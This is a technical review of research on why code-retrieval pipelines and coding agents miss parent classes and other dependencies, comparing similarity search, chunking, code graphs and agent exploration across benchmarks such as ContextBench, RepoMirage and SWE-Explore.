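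Deshpande, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Class-Level Code Generation from Natural Language Using Iterative, Tool-Enhanced Reasoning over Repository*, measured how much a class's relatives help GPT-4 write it. GPT-4 wrote whole classes for existing projects from English descriptions, with RepoCoder retrieving similar code for it, and passed all the tests on 54.7 percent of 130 Java classes. When the researchers removed each class's relatives, meaning all the other descendants of its grandparent except its parent, the pass rate fell to 42.3 percent. With vaguer descriptions, it fell from 42.1 to 29.2 percent. Each drop amounts to 16 or 17 classes.

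The parent stayed in the project throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how well siblings replace a missing parent. The models also got help from the class descriptions, which came from a summary of each class that included its parent's name and every method's signature. A model with that information is unlikely to leave out a required method. Relatives also didn't help everywhere. On 60 C# classes from a single project, RepoCoder passed only about 2 percent even with the relatives in place. These classes were on average twice as long as the Java ones, which the researchers think made them harder.

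Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern for single functions. CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 model, solved 44.7 percent of 199 Java tasks on the first attempt when given both similar code and the definitions of related types. It solved 39.5 percent without the type definitions and 27.5 percent without the similar code. The researchers explain that when a project contains a near copy of the function to be written, the copy alone is often enough.

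Retrieving similar code can also mislead the model. In one task, the model had to write a method named `addSerializer`, and the RepoCoder system retrieved a very similar method, `addKeySerializer`. The model copied it along with its field, `_keySerializers`, instead of using the right field, `_serializers`. The code compiled but failed the tests. When the prompt also listed the class's fields and methods, the model used the right field. A subclass copied from a sibling could go wrong in the same way if the sibling overrides something for a reason specific to that class, or itself breaks a rule.

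An omitted parent also matters less if it was common in the model's training data. For example, programmers extend `JSONEncoder`, a class in Python's standard library, by writing a subclass that overrides its `default` method. This pattern is so common in training data that the prompt doesn't need to include `JSONEncoder`. Pan and colleagues leave standard-library types out of their prompts for this reason. The same may hold for popular open-source frameworks and for any benchmark project that a model has memorised.

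Some parent classes set no rules that a subclass could break. For example, projects often define an empty class such as `ExportError` so that other code can catch all export errors at once. To write a new kind of export error, a model needs the name `ExportError` and its import path, but including the class's code in the context would not help further.

Cases like these may partly explain why one test of retrieval along inheritance links found no gain. They are hard to recognise in advance because the line `class CustomerExporter(RecordExporter)` would look the same if `RecordExporter` were empty. A model has to open the parent, and then the parent's parent, to find out what the class inherits.

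## Why does code search miss parent classes and other dependencies?

Most retrieval pipelines look for code that resembles the request, but a helper or parent class that the new code depends on may look nothing like it.

### Similar code and needed code

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one missed dependency in detail in *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph*. The model had to write `iteratepath`, a function from the Python file-handling library PyFilesystem that splits a path such as `docs/2026/report.txt` into a list of its parts. The original function uses `normpath`, a helper in the same file, to simplify the path first, for example by removing a doubled slash.

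AlignCoder, an embedding-based retriever, ranked the project's code by its similarity to the name, arguments and description of the new function, `iteratepath`, and kept the top five pieces. `normpath` scored 0.592 and the fifth-best piece scored 0.792, so AlignCoder left `normpath` out. The top five included `parts`, a function that also splits a path but returns the result in a different form. The model reused `parts` and produced code that gave wrong results.

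The context included the missing helper's name, because `parts` calls `normpath`. The model lacked only the definition, which a search that followed this call would have found in one step.

Similarity search can also lead to the right class but the wrong method. In *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Generation with Call Chain-Aware Multi-View Context*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a task that needed a method called `iterate_option_specs`. The search found a function similar to the target, but that function's calls led to `get_option_spec`, a different method of the same class. They warn that a model given this context may invent methods such as `get_parser_names`.

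Sometimes the needed file shares hardly any words with the request. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (2025) reports a question-answering test in which `exceptions.py` ranked eighteenth because it lacked the question's words, although it defined the error that a complete answer had to mention. For the same reason, search can easily miss a project's own error classes, such as the `InvalidInputError` that the name-converting function must raise.

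Paipuru (2026), in *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, grouped 30 coding tasks on one small web application by how easily a search could find the files they required. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted the tasks with and without a list of the ten files ranked highest by BM25, a keyword search method. On tasks whose wording matched the required files, the agent opened an average of 100 percent of those files with the list and 90 percent without it. On tasks that Paipuru judged to have no such match, the averages were 78.2 percent with the list and 76.2 percent without it.

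One of these harder tasks was to add a `logger` argument to the constructor of a parent class, `BaseRepository`. A complete change also involves `database.py`, which creates the repository objects. Paipuru claims that no keyword search would find this file, which is probably too strong. According to the paper's map of the code, `database.py` imports from the parent's file and creates an object of a class defined there, so it very likely contains the name `BaseRepository`. An exact search for that name should find the file, even though a ranking based on the whole request did not place it high enough to help.

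Similarity search seems to have the most trouble finding dependencies in other files. *CodeRAG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on writing functions from DevEval and split the results by where each function's dependencies were. Without retrieval, GPT-4o passed 12.1 percent of the tasks whose dependencies were all in the same file and 18.5 percent of those whose dependencies were all in other files. Embedding search raised the first figure to 46.8 percent but the second only to 21.7 percent, which is five more tasks out of 157. Functions in the same file tend to share vocabulary, which may explain much of the difference.

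### How much similarity search misses

Le-Anh and colleagues say similarity search misses 40 to 60 percent of true dependencies, though the range in their results table is narrower, at 43 to 48 percent. The miss rate varies a lot with the kind of dependency. The table below gives recall, in percent, for BM25, for embedding search with the UniXCoder model, and for Hydra's retriever, a version of UniXCoder trained to predict which code a function will use.

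| Benchmark | Retriever | All | Functions | Classes | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoExec | BM25 | 53.8 | 65.2 | 66.7 | 31.7 |
| RepoExec | Embedding search | 54.8 | 69.6 | 52.0 | 38.3 |
| RepoExec | Trained retriever | 92.2 | 94.2 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| DevEval | BM25 | 57.3 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 32.3 |
| DevEval | Embedding search | 51.8 | 75.6 | 51.9 | 35.1 |
| DevEval | Trained retriever | 88.8 | 87.2 | 91.9 | 88.1 |

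All three retrievers searched whole functions, classes and variables, so splitting code into fragments can't explain these misses. A very short list of results can't explain them either. Judging by their recall and precision, the two similarity methods returned roughly five to seven pieces of code for every true dependency, yet they still missed nearly half of the dependencies.

Code search does worst at finding variables, which here are mostly constants and settings defined outside any function, such as a time limit for network requests. Le-Anh and colleagues point out that developers usually train retrieval models on functions and have paid variables little attention. That may explain the embedding results, but BM25 involves no training and did even worse. A more general reason is probably that a variable's definition is often a single line, such as `MAX_WAIT = 30`, with very few words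 for a search to match. The description of a function that waits for a server may include none of those words.

The trained retriever found about nine in ten variables, so the request does contain usable clues. Its search was also easier because it covered only the target function's file and the files that file imports.

A better similarity measure might not recover much of what is missing. Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*, compared BM25 with three embedding models of different sizes on RepoEval, a benchmark in which models complete lines of Python and calls to project functions. The choice of retriever changed the share of exact matches by at most 1.1 percentage points. The code completion models had 6 to 9 billion parameters, so a stronger model might benefit more from a small improvement in the context.

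### Where the chunks are cut

Many pipelines cut files into chunks of a fixed size, and a cut can separate a parent's name from its rules. Suppose the file with `RecordExporter` began with ten more lines of code, and the index used twenty-line chunks. The class would then fall into two chunks:

```text
chunk 1:  class RecordExporter, __init__, _rows
chunk 2:  export (strips private fields), _write
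```

The word `RecordExporter` appears only in the first chunk, so a search for it would return the constructor and the required method but might not return the code that strips private fields. A model given only this chunk would probably write its own `export`, as would a model given `RecordExporter` without `BaseExporter`.

Overlapping chunks reduce the risk of splitting a class. If a new chunk started every ten lines, one of them would hold the whole class, unless the class were longer than a chunk. The overlap also fills the index with repeated code.

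Another option is to cut along the boundaries of the code itself, but this can lose information too. Function chunking, one of four methods that Wu and colleagues compared, makes each function or method a separate chunk. By that definition, the line `class CustomerExporter(RecordExporter)` belongs to no chunk, so the index loses the only written link to the parent. Their declaration chunking keeps class lines and method signatures but drops the code inside methods and any function whose name starts with an underscore. Applied to `RecordExporter`, it would apparently keep the signature of `export` but lose `_rows` and `_write`, the two methods that `CustomerExporter` has to supply or override.

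Function chunking did worst of the four chunking methods in their tests, and the other three came within about two points of each other. On calls to project functions, the models exactly matched the original code 42.3 percent of the time with function chunks, 46.2 percent with plain overlapping windows and 34.1 percent with no retrieval. The researchers say function chunks did worse because they leave out code outside functions and are often so short that ten of them don't fill the space available in the prompt.

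Le-Anh and colleagues found a much larger effect in the other direction. When they replaced chunks of 2,048 tokens with whole functions, classes and variables, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder nearly doubled its Pass@1 on DevEval, from 8.5 to 16.7 percent. Their index kept whole classes and variables, which function chunking does not. They also used a different task. Wu and colleagues had models complete a line with most of the file provided, while DevEval requires a whole function, so a missing definition probably hurts performance more on DevEval.

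Two further results are closer to those of Wu and colleagues. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cAST, a method that splits code along syntactic boundaries, raised the recall of the top five results on RepoEval by 4.3 points. *MatClaw* (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on 300 questions about a materials science library. It answered 94.3 to 96.0 percent correctly with fixed-width chunks and 97.0 percent with chunks that followed syntax and noted the enclosing class. An agent that can search again, as this one could, may recover from a bad split. None of these experiments measured how often a split separates a class from one of its rules.

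### What search rules leave out

A code graph stores links such as calls and imports, so a retriever can follow them instead of relying on similarity. The retriever still needs rules about where to start and which links to follow. RepoScope, built by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, starts from the functions and classes that the target function can use directly and follows their links.

RepoScope also missed `normpath`. Liu, Wang and colleagues explain that RepoScope starts from imported code, and a function doesn't need to import a helper from its own file. RepoScope did find `relativefrom`, which calls `iteratepath`, but that code didn't help the model work out how to simplify the path.

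This explanation doesn't fit RepoScope's description well. In that description, "imports" links also cover code in the same file, so `normpath`, which is defined in the target's file, should have been a starting point. It didn't reach the prompt, perhaps because the released program differs from the description, or because RepoScope found `normpath` but ranked it too low, since it keeps only the five best chains of links.

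Hydra can miss parent classes for a different reason. As the paper describes it, the trained retriever looks at the target's own file and the files imported there, which leaves much less code to search. The file with `CustomerExporter` imports `record_exporter.py`, so the retriever would consider `RecordExporter`. But only `record_exporter.py` imports `base_exporter.py`. If the search stops at direct imports, it can never return `BaseExporter`, however good the retriever's predictions are.

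### Why parent classes are harder to find than helpers

Following calls can lead a search to a helper, but a method that overrides another need not mention its parent at all. Suppose a pipeline has to fill in one method of `CustomerExporter`, the `_write` that saves records as JSON. The correct body is a single line that uses `json.dumps` and `self._store`. That line doesn't refer to `export`, although `export` decides when `_write` runs and which fields it receives. The calls between the classes are:

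```text
export (parent)       ->  _rows, _write (subclass)
__init__ (subclass)   ->  __init__ (parent)
_write (subclass)     ->  json.dumps (standard library)
```

A search that starts at the new `_write` and follows the calls it makes ends in Python's standard library. A search from the subclass's constructor could reach the parent's constructor, but a retriever that returns one function at a time would still miss `export`.

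Similarity search can also miss `export`. In a project with five other exporters, their `_write` methods would probably all look more like the new one than `export` does, so they could fill a top-five list.

Two of the newer retrievers follow or learn only the links from a function to the code it uses. In DyRetriever, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, a language model picks some starting functions and then follows only their calls and lazy imports, which are imports placed inside a function so that they run only when needed. The researchers left out a function's callers because finding them means searching the whole project, whereas a function's own code shows what it calls.

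Hydra's retriever was trained on functions from 2,864 Python projects. The training data labelled code as a dependency of a function only if the function explicitly invoked it. All other code in the function's file and in the imported files served as examples of code not to retrieve.

Neither paper tests parent classes separately, so what follows is an inference from the two designs. DyRetriever would return `export` only if the model chose it, or something that leads to it, as a starting point. The model could do so, because it first sees a list of files and then the names of the functions in the files it selects. If it chose poorly, the exploration would not correct the mistake.

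The problem looks worse for Hydra, because an overriding method often doesn't invoke anything in its parent. In those cases, the parent would have appeared as irrelevant in the training data. The retriever's recall of about 90 percent for classes applies to classes that a function uses in its body, for example to create an object, so it doesn't contradict this. The gold context in ContextBench, by contrast, includes parent classes.

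Graphs can store inheritance links, and some retrievers follow them in both directions. The formula in *Reliable Graph-RAG for Codebases* (2026) starts with a set of retrieved classes, V₀, and adds every class within d steps of them:

V_d = V₀ ∪ (all N_d(v) for v in V₀)

N_d(v) is the set of classes within d steps of class v. Steps can follow links such as "extends" (the Java term for inheriting) forward, backward, or both ways. Starting from `CustomerExporter`, one step forward reaches `RecordExporter` and two steps reach `BaseExporter`. But the formula works only if the first search finds a class related to the ones needed.

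RepoScope's graph also has inheritance links, and its rules would allow a chain from `RecordExporter` to `BaseExporter` to `export`. That chain would have to rank in the top five to be included. Even then, the code that strips private fields would still be missing, because the example prompt from Liu, Zhang and colleagues shows the methods on such chains as signatures with short descriptions.

### Links that are not in the text

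Hu and colleagues argue that current retrieval rarely gives models a systematic view of how callers use a function. Even a search for callers can miss that `export` calls the `_write` method in `CustomerExporter`. The parent's code contains only `self._write(name, public)`, and `self` can be an object of any subclass. Python picks which version to run while the program is running, which programmers call dynamic dispatch. A simple analysis of the text would link the call to the parent's own `_write` instead.

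*A Hybrid Approach for Automated Security Pattern Recovery* (2026) lists links of this kind that its developers had to add to the graph produced by Joern, a code analysis tool. A Java interface is a list of methods that other classes must supply. When a program called a method through an interface from an outside library, Joern's graph didn't connect the call to the project's own version of the method. The developers added the link by matching class hierarchies, method names and numbers of parameters.

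They also had to add links that frameworks create. Spring, a widely used Java framework, builds many of a program's objects itself, so a program may check a password with `passwordEncoder.matches(raw, hash)` without containing any line that creates `passwordEncoder`. Spring creates it by running a method annotated with `@Bean`. That method determines how the program checks passwords, but no project code needs to call it. Similarly, if a function has a parameter with the default value `Depends(verify)`, the Python web framework FastAPI runs `verify` before the function, even though the function's body never calls it.

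Some definitions aren't in the source files. Lombok, a Java tool, generates methods from annotations, so a programmer who writes `@Getter` above a class can call `getName()` without writing that method. Hausberger (2026), in *Enhanced repository-level code comprehension through knowledge graphs for large language models*, argues that text-based retrieval therefore misses critical dependencies in projects that use Spring and Lombok. On Hausberger's own benchmarks for such projects, a system with a code graph averaged a quality score of 97.7 percent, compared with 89.4 percent for OpenHands, an agent that reads files. The agent still did fairly well, perhaps because a model trained on many Spring projects can often predict what an annotation does.

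Reflection is harder still, because it lets a program look up a class or method by a name it builds while running. An exporter program might read the word `Customer` from a settings file, add `Exporter` to it, and create an object of the class with that name. The code that creates the object would not mention `CustomerExporter`, so neither a word search nor a call graph would show where the program uses it.

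*Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness* (2026) gives an example of this problem in OPAL, a tool that works out which Java methods call which. The example program looks up a class by a name that isn't fixed in the code, and OPAL misses the resulting call to a method named `hello`. OPAL doesn't warn that a call may be missing, so someone who relies on its results could conclude that nothing uses `hello` and delete it. The paper also cites an earlier evaluation in which OPAL handled 6 of 16 tests of reflection, the Java feature that allows such lookups.

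## Do agents that explore the codebase themselves miss less?

In published comparisons, agents that can keep searching find more of the code they need than fixed pipelines do. They still miss a good deal of it, and many of their failures come after they have found it.

### How an agent looks for code, and where it goes wrong

An agent looking for a parent class follows names from file to file, as in the earlier JSON example, until it decides that it has read enough. Where it looks next depends largely on what it has already read. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) reports that agents mentioned about 50 files per run and opened 6.5, and that they chose which files to open from names in their own earlier output, which covered a tiny part of the project. A poor start can therefore limit which files an agent finds later.

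An agent can miss relevant code by searching for the wrong term. In one *ContextBench* case, Django, a Python web framework, ignored a time zone setting in projects with several databases. The agent OpenHands searched for the name of a function that only the MySQL database has, so all the results were in Django's MySQL code. SQLite and Oracle needed the same fix, but OpenHands listed their folders without opening any of the files. It even reproduced the bug in SQLite because it had trouble running MySQL, but then it fixed only the MySQL code.

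An agent can also open the right file and read too little of it. Prometheus, an agent that searches a code graph, had to fix a bug that made the Python library Requests send the word "None" as a web header instead of leaving the header out. It read two methods of the class `CaseInsensitiveDict` but not its constructor, then wrote code that creates an object of that class. Twenty-six tests failed, and the researchers blame the unread constructor.

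The remaining danger is that agents stop exploring too early. In the automotive study, they followed a chain of ancestor classes for a level or two and then answered.

### How much of the needed code agents find

*ContextBench*, from February 2026, measures these misses on tasks from 66 projects in eight programming languages. The researchers chose the tasks from about 4,500 in four older benchmarks, favouring those that few agents had solved or whose fixes touched distant parts of the code. Agents would presumably score higher on ordinary bug reports.

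Developers needed about 40 minutes per task to trace the gold context, which averages four files and 460 lines. For 82 tasks, the researchers had more than one correct fix, and the gold contexts they derived from those fixes overlapped by 95 percent on average. This overlap is reassuring, but the fixes all did the same thing in slightly different code, so the check is weaker evidence about solutions with a different design.

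Five agents, all running GPT-5, attempted a 500-task subset. Before submitting a fix, each agent had to list the code it considered essential. The recall and precision percentages below are based on comparing that list with the gold context.

| Agent | How it finds code | File recall | Line recall | Line precision | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Fixed stages | 60.9 | 46.1 | 31.8 | 45.2 |
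| mini-SWE-agent | Basic shell commands | 68.2 | 60.6 | 30.1 | 47.2 |
| SWE-agent | Special search and viewing tools | 72.6 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 49.0 |
| OpenHands | Special file tools | 73.3 | 47.2 | 20.3 | 49.0 |
| Prometheus | Code graph | 71.7 | 58.4 | 19.5 | 51.2 |

Agentless is the closest of the five to a fixed pipeline, since it chooses files, then functions, then edits, and never goes back. It had the lowest recall and Pass@1. In one failure, involving the Django error E028, it selected ten files but not the one that produces the error, and its later stages worked only with those ten. An agent that could run an exact search for `E028` would very likely have found the missing file.

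The four agents that explore the codebase found 7 to 12 percentage points more of the gold files than Agentless but solved only 2 to 6 points more of the tasks. Elaborate exploration tools also added little. Prometheus solved 20 more of the 500 tasks than mini-SWE-agent, which has no special tools for finding code, and SWE-agent and OpenHands each solved nine more. All three found more of the gold files than mini-SWE-agent but fewer of the gold lines. The researchers conclude that such agents may be over-engineered. The choice of model made a bigger difference. With mini-SWE-agent, Pass@1 ranged from 36.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 53.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

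Agents also opened some gold code that they then left off their final lists. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 18 and 20 percent of the gold code they had opened, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral's Devstral 2 dropped 43 and 44 percent. If those shares apply to lines, GPT-5 opened about 74 percent of the gold lines and listed 61 percent, while Devstral 2 opened about 72 percent and listed 40 percent. By that estimate, the two models differed much less in how much they opened than in how much they listed, and both left about a quarter of the gold code unopened.

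The researchers treat the dropped code as code the agent found but did not use. But the agents wrote the lists themselves, and an agent could use a definition and leave it off the list.

### When an agent never opens the right file

*Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tests whether agents can find the right files, without asking for a fix. The July 2026 benchmark has 427 samples from 25 projects, and 345 of the samples have at least one gold file to find. An agent might get the output of a failing test and have to find the source file that causes the failure, or get a reviewer's comment and have to find the other files it affects. The requests don't contain the exact paths of the gold files.

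The researchers logged agents on 287 of these samples. The agent running GPT-5.4-mini opened none of the gold files in 35 percent of the samples. Codex opened none in 27 percent with GPT-5.4 and 29 percent with the newer GPT-5.5. Some of these misses may be less serious, because the gold labels do not cover every file that could have helped. An agent doing a real task could also run its code and learn from the error that something was missing.

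Agents still did much better than a search list of similar length. Codex with GPT-5.4 opened or mentioned about six files per sample and reached a gold file in 73 percent of samples, while the top five results of the best embedding search included one in 41 percent. The top twenty results did better than the agent, at 79 percent. In 17 percent of samples, those twenty results included a gold file that the agent never opened, and in 10 percent the agent opened one that the search missed.

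A small follow-up experiment suggests that agents stop searching too early. Qin and Xie gave GPT-5.5 tools for listing, searching and reading files, with a limit of 16 tool calls, and tested it on 45 samples. With no files to start from, it made 3.7 calls on average and reached a gold file in 23 samples. When they first gave it a few random non-gold files, it made 8.5 calls on average and reached a gold file in 33 samples. The content of the random files is very unlikely to have helped, so the most likely explanation is that they kept the agent searching. With only one run per sample, some of the difference could be due to chance.

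The agent also had to submit three files, scored by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect answer. It scored 0.32 without help and 0.63 when the researchers gave it the gold files at the start. The second score may be close to the highest possible, because the samples average only about 1.4 gold files and any extra file lowers precision.

The other 82 samples have no gold file. In 50 of them, the project's maintainers had traced the reported problem to something outside the project, such as another library or a user's mistake. The remaining 32 pair a problem with the wrong project. Qin and Xie tested three search methods on these samples, but no agents. Each method returned nothing if its best match scored below a threshold.

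The word-matching method correctly returned nothing for all 32 wrong projects but for only 34 percent of the 50 real cases. When the researchers tuned the thresholds without the wrong-project samples, all three methods did worse than if they had always returned files. BM25 returned nothing in 98 percent of the real cases, but it also returned nothing for about four in five requests that had a gold file. A low similarity score is therefore poor evidence that a project lacks the needed code. How often an agent would recognise that the code is missing is still untested.

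### Hiding the route to the code

High scores on bug-fixing benchmarks may require little exploration. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 opened just one file in 54 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved, and at most three in 88 percent. The researchers therefore rewrote the benchmark's projects to be harder to navigate without changing how the programs behaved.

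They made three changes. Imports of outside libraries now passed through a chain of four extra files. Constants moved out of the code into separate data files. And the file that needed fixing got a new name, with a folder in its old place that loads it and several near copies beside it as decoys. In the exporter project, the last change might look like this:

```text
before   csv_export.py            the real code

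after    csv_export/__init__.py   loads the real code
         csv_export_v1.py         a near copy that nothing uses
         csv_export_v2.py         the real code, renamed
```

The researchers checked that the existing tests still passed and that the original fix still worked. They then ran eight models in mini-SWE-agent on the same bug reports. On average, the models solved 66.8 percent of the tasks in the original projects and 49.8 percent in the altered ones. The average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest relative drop in tasks solved, from 75.2 to 63.2 percent, and GPT-4.1 had the largest, from 38.4 to 18.2 percent.

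The paper also compares 66.8 percent with 25.3 percent, but the lower figure comes from mostly different tasks. The researchers kept the bug reports whose fixes span several files and replaced the rest with puzzles about the alterations, in which the agent had to restore an erased file in an import chain, identify the real file among the decoys, or match missing names to constants. The 41-point gap therefore reflects both the altered projects and the difficulty of the new tasks. The multi-file bug reports were already hard in the original projects, where the models solved 35 percent on average. In the altered projects they solved 18 percent.

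Li and colleagues argue that the agents read more files but failed to work out how the files fit together. In the altered projects, the agents spent longer exploring before their first edit and were more likely to follow one search with another. A short hint that explained the alterations but not which file to edit raised GPT-5's success rate on the import-chain puzzles from 11 to 82 percent. Having one agent explore and write a summary and a second make the edits also helped all four models the researchers tried it on.

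Memorisation may also explain part of the drop. The paper cites earlier work in which strong models named the faulty file in SWE-bench tasks with up to 76 percent accuracy without seeing how the project was organised. Renaming that file would make that memory less useful. The decoys are also artificial. Few real projects keep several subtly wrong copies of a file side by side, although import chains and separate settings files are common.

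### Reaching the right code and still failing

In *Coherence Collapse* (2026; summarized by Columbia University's DAPLab), Kim, Wang and colleagues studied what agents did before they failed. They compared 16,758 runs, from three agents and seven models, with the accepted fix for each task. For each failed run, they checked whether the agent had opened at least half of the files that the fix changes, seen at least half of the functions it changes, and edited at least half of those functions.

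With SWE-agent and OpenHands, the five stronger models passed all three checks in 60 to 69 percent of their failures on SWE-bench Verified, meaning they edited the right functions but still got the fix wrong. The researchers sorted 914 such failures from SWE-agent and labeled 40 percent "coherence collapse", where the agent made progress and then undid it. In 266 runs, it edited the right file at least three times and none of the edits survived. In 97 others, it wrote something close to the accepted fix and later overwrote it. Five of those overwritten edits matched the accepted fix exactly, and all five passed the tests when the researchers resubmitted them.

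How often agents find the right code depends heavily on the benchmark. On PolyBench Verified, which has tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, GPT-5 edited the right functions in only 31 percent of its failures, compared with 68 percent on SWE-bench Verified. In 60 percent of the PolyBench failures, it had opened too few of the right files or seen too few of the right functions.

For missing dependencies, the bigger problem is how the study defines the right code. It counts only functions that the accepted fix changes, about two per task. A parent class that the agent needed to read but not edit doesn't count, so an agent could change the right method, break a rule in an unread parent, and still count as having reached the right code. When the researchers added functions one call away from the fix, more failures counted as search failures. They preferred the narrow definition because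 the wider one made the reference nearly twelve times larger and blurred the differences between kinds of failure. The 60 to 69 percent shows that agents often find the place to edit, but not that they had all the context they needed.

### Have the gaps narrowed?

Newer models still miss code they need to change. In *LoLBench*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents design proposals for 29 large systems averaging 2.4 million lines of code. The best agents, both running Claude Opus 5, completed 14 percent of the 100 tasks, while agents running GPT-5.6 Sol completed at most 5 percent. The researchers describe failure to find all the code that needed changing as a major bottleneck.

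*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents on 120 tasks that each require changes in at least two repositories. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 42.5 percent. In one failure, it changed only the Go version of a tool made by Sentry, although the request also covered the Python and Ruby versions. Depending on the model and agent, 21 to 38 percent of the failures involved a repository that the agent didn't realise it had to change. For every model except Gemini 3.8 Flash, most failures came after the agent had edited all the right repositories.

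*VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between opening code and selecting it in work on security flaws. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, opened 73 to 92 percent of the gold code blocks but cited only 9 to 36 percent as evidence. The share they opened looks higher than in *ContextBench*, but each task had only about four gold blocks, compared with about twenty there.

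None of these benchmarks repeats an earlier test with newer models, and the tasks have become larger as the models have improved, so neither the 14 percent score on systems of 2.4 million lines nor the *VulContextBench* figures show whether agents have become better or worse at finding code. The closest thing to a direct comparison is in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, where GPT-5.5 missed every gold file in six more of the 287 samples than GPT-5.4 did, a difference too small to mean much. None of these tests includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

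## How much of the failure comes from missing context, and how much from the model?

When a model writes code that doesn't fit a project, either it never saw the code it needed or it saw that code and still made a mistake. Some people think missing context is the main cause, since models already write good standalone code, and they argue that better search should fix much of the problem. The invented `isfile` method fits this view. Others argue that models often fail even when given the right code. In the automotive study, small models still gave wrong answers when the prompt included every ancestor class, and agents on SWE-bench Verified often edited the right functions but got the fix wrong.

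To test whether failures come from missing context or from the model, researchers have removed the needed code, supplied it, and changed the mix of code in a prompt of fixed size. The results seem to conflict, but differences in how capable the models are and in what they memorized during training explain why.

### Taking the needed code away

*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 848 issues, or reported problems, from 203 projects in ten programming languages. It includes only issues that at least two runs by strong models had solved. For each issue, the core code is the lines that all the successful runs had read, plus a few passages that a language model judged essential. The researchers then checked the result by hand.

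One experiment measured the effect of missing code by having GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini try to fix issues in copies of the projects that showed 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the core code. It used two groups of 150 issues, one easier and one harder.

On the easier issues, the success rate stayed low until half the core code was visible, then jumped as that share rose from 50 to 75 percent, apparently because a fix needs several pieces of code at once. Similarly, in the exporter project, providing `RecordExporter` without `BaseExporter` was not enough to prevent the leak. The success rate changed much less on the harder issues, which the researchers suggest were beyond the models regardless of the code provided.

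In a second version of the test, random code from outside the core replaced the missing part. This made almost no difference once 75 percent of the core code was visible, but it lowered the success rate by 7 to 9 points when none was. *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, an article on the news site The Decoder, concludes "Filter less, read more". This goes too far because random code is easy to ignore, but code that looks relevant can mislead a model. The function `parts`, for example, looked like the right helper for `iteratepath` and led a model to a wrong answer.

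Zhang and colleagues also compared search methods. Each method chose up to five passages of code for each of 150 issues, and a model then tried to fix the issue using only those passages. The coverage figures below come from the paper's main evaluation of the same methods.

| Who chose the visible code | Core lines covered | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| BM25 | 2.1% | 12.7% |
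| Claude Code | 15.4% | 48.0% |
| Codex | 19.4% | 50.3% |
| CoSIL, which searches a code graph | 78.8% | 59.3% |
| The researchers (the core code itself) | 95.3% | 59.7% |

The caption on the success rates names only GPT-5.4, but one model can't score 59.7 percent on 150 issues, because that isn't a whole number of issues. The figures are very probably the average of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro that the paper's text describes.

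The table gives a rough estimate of how many failures come from missing context. The models failed on 49.7 percent of the issues with the code Codex chose and on 40.3 percent with the core code, so better context would have removed about a fifth of the failures. With the code BM25 chose, they failed on 87.3 percent, and better context would have removed just over half of the failures. The share of failures that comes from missing context therefore depends heavily on how good the search is.

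Neither figure is exact. Some of the 40.3 percent may also come from missing context, because the models could not open anything outside the core code, even if their own solution needed it. But the benchmark leaves out every issue that the strong models couldn't solve, so it understates how often the model causes the failure.

The code chosen by the five general-purpose agents was enough to solve 41 to 50 percent of the issues, even though it covered only 14 to 19 percent of the core lines, well short of the threshold above 50 percent. Coverage is low partly because the core code is long, averaging 1,578 lines in about five passages. An agent that picks out one faulty 40-line function will score badly even if that function is all the model needs. The agents also chose the code they thought most important, while the researchers' experiment presumably removed passages without regard to importance.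 The percentage of core lines covered is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has enough code.

### Supplying the needed code

The best-known attempts to give models the right definitions produced small gains, at least with small models, which suggests that missing context is not the whole problem.

Le-Anh and colleagues found that Hydra's trained retriever, described earlier, raised recall on RepoExec from 54 percent with BM25 to 92 percent, but Pass@1 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder rose only from 20.8 to 22.0 percent, or about four more tasks out of 355. On DevEval, recall rose from 57 to 89 percent and Pass@1 from 16.7 to 16.8 percent. Adding five pieces of similar code to the retrieved definitions raised Pass@1 on RepoExec from 22.0 to 23.3 percent. They argue that the definitions provide the materials and the similar code shows how to use them.

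The retriever's precision on RepoExec was 11 percent, so about nine in ten of the pieces it returned were irrelevant. The model may have been too weak to use the right definitions, or the irrelevant pieces may have kept it from using them.

In *GRACG* (2025), Fedorov, Zarubin and Ivanov gave three models of about 7 billion parameters the correct code from other files, with no irrelevant code added. When the models also had the surrounding code from the file they were working in, DeepSeek Coder's pass rate rose from 41.2 to 42.6 percent, StarCoder2's from 40.9 to 41.2 and CodeLlama's from 44.2 to 44.4. The researchers call these improvements non-significant.

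Only about 30 percent of the tasks depend on code in other files, so adding that code could hardly help with the rest. Even if all of DeepSeek Coder's gain came from the dependent tasks, its pass rate on them rose by only about 5 points. The other two models gained a point or less. By contrast, giving each model the rest of the current file raised its pass rate by 14 to 17 points.

Fedorov and colleagues also found that some DevEval projects had broken files or tests. With those projects removed, the score without any context was 26.6 percent, compared with the 12.5 percent originally published. A task with a broken test fails whatever context the model is given, so results on the original DevEval, including Hydra's, may understate what better context achieves.

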